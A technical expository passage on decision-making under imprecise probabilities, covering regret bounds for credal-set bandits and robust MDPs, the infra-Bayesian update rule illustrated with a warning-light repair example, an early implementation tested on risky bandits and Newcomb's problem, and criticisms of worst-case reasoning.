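Kosoy proves that the regret over $N$ rounds is of order $\sqrt N$, up to logarithmic factors, even with infinitely many possible actions. The main assumption is that each hypothesis constrains only the average outcome, through linear equations. For example, "beach trips plus cinema trips average 5,000" qualifies, but "beach trips average at most 3,000" does not, because it is an inequality. The hypotheses must also depend linearly on a limited number of unknown parameters, and the constant in the bound grows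 with the square of that number. If every hypothesis that would lead to a wrong action also predicts average outcomes a fixed distance from the true ones, the regret grows only with $\ln N$.

The restriction to equations matters because designers often know limits rather than exact averages. Kosoy shows that inequalities can make learning much slower. In one family of problems with actions described by 21 numbers, the regret of any algorithm grows at least as fast as $N^{0.9}$, and the exponent approaches 1 as the actions get more complex. The range from 0.3 to 0.9 is also an inequality, but it doesn't cause this difficulty because there are only two arms. Kosoy and Pathak point out that Exp3, a standard algorithm for arbitrarily changing rewards, achieves regret of order $\sqrt T$ over $T$ rounds, up to logarithms, when the number of actions is finite.

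Appel and Kosoy extend the theory to tasks with several states by treating a whole policy as one action and a whole episode as one outcome. The agent then learns an unknown robust MDP with $S$ states, $A$ actions and episodes of $H$ steps. Nobody has to give it the uncertainty sets. If nature always has a way to hold the expected reward for the rest of an episode to at most 1, the regret over $T$ episodes is at most of order

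$$\sqrt{H^2 S^3 A\,T},$$

again up to logarithms. Tian and colleagues' rate was $T^{2/3}$. With $H = 20$, 10 states and two actions, the new bound is about $894\sqrt T$. Since the regret here cannot exceed $T$, the bound has no content until about 800,000 episodes have passed, even without its constants. The sets are also separate for each state and action, so the benchmark has the overcaution of rectangular sets. In Grand-Clément's example with one good and one bad action, it would be 0.

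The method forecasts outcomes with a kind of prediction market. Each hypothesis has a bettor, whose bets make money if the hypothesis is true and the market's forecast lies outside its credal set. The algorithm sets the forecasts so that the bettors' total wealth never changes, so a bettor with a true hypothesis can't keep winning forever, and the forecasts must end up close to that hypothesis's credal set. But a forecast inside the set can still overestimate the reward. For example, if the true hypothesis is that an arm's reward is at least 0.7 and the actual reward is 0.8, a forecast of 0.9 is too high but still consistent with the hypothesis. To correct this, the method adds a pessimistic bettor that makes money whenever the forecasts overestimate the reward.

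The market needs little data to learn. For 1,000 hypotheses, its total forecasting error stays below $\ln(2 \times 1000/0.05) \approx 10.6$ with 95% probability, however long the run. This error is a squared distance between the forecast and the true set, summed over all rounds. However, Appel and Kosoy do not offer an efficient algorithm for the calculations.

Kosoy and Pathak give a polynomial-time algorithm for the case where actions and average outcomes each fill a ball, the reward is a linear function of both, and the constraints are linear equations whose solution sets are never close to tangent to the ball of outcomes. Its regret over $T$ rounds is of order $\sqrt T$, up to logarithms, and no algorithm can achieve a better rate. An earlier version played each action for a fixed number of rounds and had regret of order $T^{2/3}$. The new version ends a block of rounds as soon as the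 outcomes contradict what the agent believed possible, an improvement they credit to the model GPT-6 Astra working from their notes. Over a million rounds, it reduces regret from 10,000 to 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

Small changes make the problem NP-hard, such as replacing the ball of outcomes with a simplex (the set of all probability distributions over a finite list of outcomes) or letting the actions fill a general shape with flat sides. A simplex is a natural choice for modeling, for instance, a patient who has or lacks each of three symptoms. In these cases, finding the best action is hard even when the true hypothesis is known. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a problem in which finding the best action for a known hypothesis is easy but learning is hard. The traffic lights fall outside the tractable case too, because waiting time isn't a linear function of how long the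 lights stay red.

### Updating without abandoning the plan

An agent that faces a sequence of decisions has to revise its credal set as it gets new information. The obvious method is to apply Bayes' rule to every distribution in the set, but this can make the agent abandon a plan it had good reason to choose.

Suppose a machine has a warning light. If the light stays off, the run earns 1. If it comes on, a robot can shut the machine down, which earns 0.4, or attempt a repair, which earns 1 if it works and 0 if it fails. The credal set comes from two models. In model A the light comes on in half of all runs and repairs work 20% of the time. In model B it comes on in 90% of runs and repairs work 80% of the time.

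| | Repair | Shut down |
|---|---|---|
| Before the run, model A | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Before the run, model B | 0.82 | 0.46 |
| Before the run, worst case | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| Light on, model A | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Light on, model B | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Light on, worst case | 0.20 | 0.40 |

Before the run, repairing is the better plan. Once the light is on, the robot that has updated both models prefers to shut down. Over many runs, this switch lowers its guaranteed average from 0.60 to 0.46.

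Infra-Bayesianism, a framework that Vanessa Kosoy developed with Alex Appel, has an update rule that prevents this. The podcast AXRP (2021) introduces it as a way to handle environments outside the agent's range of hypotheses, and environments that can simulate what the agent will do. In finite form, each member of the set is a distribution $\mu$ with a weight $\lambda$ and an offset $b$, and it values a reward $f$ at

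$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[f] + b.$$

At the start $\lambda = 1$ and $b = 0$. Suppose the agent observes an event to which $\mu$ gave probability $p$, and the runs that this rules out would have earned $\bar g$ on average. Then

$$\lambda \leftarrow \lambda p, \qquad b \leftarrow b + \lambda(1-p)\,\bar g,$$

where both right-hand sides use the old $\lambda$, and $\mu$ changes by Bayes' rule. The offset keeps the value of the branches that did not happen.

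When the light comes on, model A gets a weight of 0.5 and an offset of 0.5, and model B gets a weight of 0.9 and an offset of 0.1. Model A now values the repair at $0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.60$, the same as before the run. The other three values also return to those in the first two rows of the table, so the robot still chooses the repair. The final rescaling is the same for every member, so it does not change the ranking. If the set contains only one distribution, the weight and offset affect all actions equally, so the rule gives the same decisions as Bayes' rule.

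The drawback is that a decision now depends on what would have happened in runs that can no longer occur. This makes sense for a robot that goes through hundreds of runs, because the plan's guarantee is an average over all of them. An operator with one machine whose light is already on may care only about the last row. A rectangular set would also remove the conflict, but only by including a model that combines the frequent warnings of model B with the poor repairs of model A. The robot would then plan to shut down from the start, with a guarantee of 0.46.

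### A first implementation

In May 2026, Aryal and colleagues built the first reinforcement learning agent that uses this rule. It handles only problems without states. It stores just the corner points of each set, which is enough because the update never creates new ones. Given a single distribution, the agent made exactly the same choices as an ordinary Bayesian agent.

One test again used the slot machines with a possible loss of 1000. The infra-Bayesian agent assigned ordinary probabilities to which arm pays more often, but none to whether the world is risky. The Bayesian agents in the table always pick the arm with the highest expected reward.

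| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Median regret | Runs with a loss of 1000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior 99% | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior 1% | 609.6 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior 1% | 0.4 | 1.5% |

Without a prior for risk, the agent did as well in risky worlds as a Bayesian agent given their probability. It did worse in safe worlds, where its regret of 39.6 equals 99 pulls of the worse arm, since the better arm gives 0.4 more reward per pull.

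The other main test was Newcomb's problem, a thought experiment about an environment that responds to the agent's policy. A transparent box holds \$1. An opaque box holds \$10 if a predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. The agent may take the opaque box or both. If the predictor is right with probability $\alpha$, taking one box earns $10\alpha$ on average and taking both earns

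$$11(1-\alpha) + \alpha = 11 - 10\alpha,$$

so one box is better when $\alpha$ exceeds 0.55. The agent chose correctly on both sides of this threshold. A causal decision theorist, who reasons that the choice can't change what is already in the box, takes both even when the predictor is nearly perfect.

This is relevant to users and drivers who anticipate an agent's behaviour. But the agent knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy in advance, so it had nothing to learn and faced no Knightian uncertainty. It succeeded because it evaluated whole policies and let the environment depend on them, which an agent with a single distribution could also do. Aryal and colleagues list multi-step tasks, continuous states and large hypothesis classes as future work, and say their regret bounds still grow in proportion to time.

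### Is one prior enough?

Critics say that the worst-case rule ignores useful evidence, and one of Aryal and colleagues' own experiments seems to support them. One arm gives a reward with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, the other with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and an unknown mechanism chooses both probabilities anew at every step. The agent always pulls the second arm because its worst case is better, even if the first arm keeps giving more reward. Aryal and colleagues defend this as correct because the mechanism might be making the first arm look attractive only to lower its reward once the agent chooses it.

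That defence is weaker than it sounds. Exp3's regret against the best fixed arm is at most about $2\sqrt{TA\ln A}$, which is 745 for two arms and 100,000 pulls. Always pulling the second arm guarantees 40,000, so Exp3 guarantees at least 39,255 whatever the mechanism does. If the first arm yields its maximum rate of 0.7 throughout, Exp3 receives at least 69,255, while an agent that doesn't learn may receive only 40,000, which is over 40% less. Not learning raises the guaranteed reward by less than 2%.

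The fault lies in how the experimenters set up this agent, not in the use of sets. Evidence matters in these models only when it can distinguish between sets, and this agent had a single hypothesis, the two ranges, so no observation could make it prefer another. With a second hypothesis in which the first arm always yields at least 0.6, a learner of the kind that Appel and Kosoy study would have to take advantage of that arm for as long as the observations fit the hypothesis.

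A set can also be too wide for learning. Rinard argues in *Against Radical Credal Imprecision* that an agent whose credence spreads over the whole interval from 0 to 1 whenever it lacks evidence cannot learn from experience in certain cases. This could happen if a credal set contains every possible prior for how often an arm gives a reward. Some of those priors are so concentrated on low rates that a thousand rewards in a row hardly change them, so the lower expectation stays near 0 when Bayes' rule is applied to each prior.

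This leads to the second criticism, that the agent's choices and guarantees depend on how the designer draws the set. In the example with the fixed arm, raising the other arm's lower limit from 0.3 to 0.51 reverses the choice. Learning reduces the problem, since the designer can include many sets and the agent can use data to choose among them. But one of the sets still has to be true and narrow enough to be useful, and the set of all distributions, though always true, is too broad to guarantee anything. A hypothesis also has to describe the outcomes that the agent observes. Since the agent calculates its reward from those outcomes, a stuck sensor can make the reward wrong as well as the observation.

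The third criticism is that a Bayesian agent with a better prior would do just as well. Aryal and colleagues concede that in the experiment with two ranges, a uniform prior picks the same arm as their agent. In the risky worlds, the regret figures imply that the trapped arm causes the loss in 1% of pulls. If the risky world has probability $q$, the trapped arm pays $0.7 - 10q$ on average and the other pays 0.3, so a Bayesian agent that knows which arm wins more often avoids the trapped arm whenever $q$ is above 4%. The Bayesian agent in the experiment failed because its prior was 1%, and a prior of 5% would have made it cautious.

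Such a prior usually exists for any one decision, because the worst-case choice is also the best choice for someone who believes in the least favourable distribution. But that distribution depends on the reward. With Ellsberg's unknown urn, a cautious agent has to believe that red is rare when it bets on red and that black is rare when it bets on black, so no single prior makes it cautious about both bets. This matters much more for an agent that faces many tasks in the same environment than for a controller with one fixed reward.

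Defenders also reject the idea that designers could always write down a better prior. Brittany Gelb's essay *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (2025) starts from agents that do not or cannot consider the true environment possible when they begin to learn. Appel and Kosoy argue that any family of models containing an exact description of the physical world would be intractably large, since the world does far more computing than the agent. A partial description can be short and true. For example, "the total number of trips is constant on average" leaves out the weather and the films, so it cannot be wrong about them.

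This is the best argument for sets, but the experiments so far do not test it. In the risky worlds, the Bayesian agent's prior included the true world but gave it too little weight. In the experiment with two ranges, Aryal and colleagues gave the Bayesian agents priors that put all their probability on one extreme combination of payoffs, which few designers would choose. A fair test needs an environment too complex for either agent to model in full, a Bayesian agent with the best prior its designers can build, and a competing agent that is given only a few true constraints.
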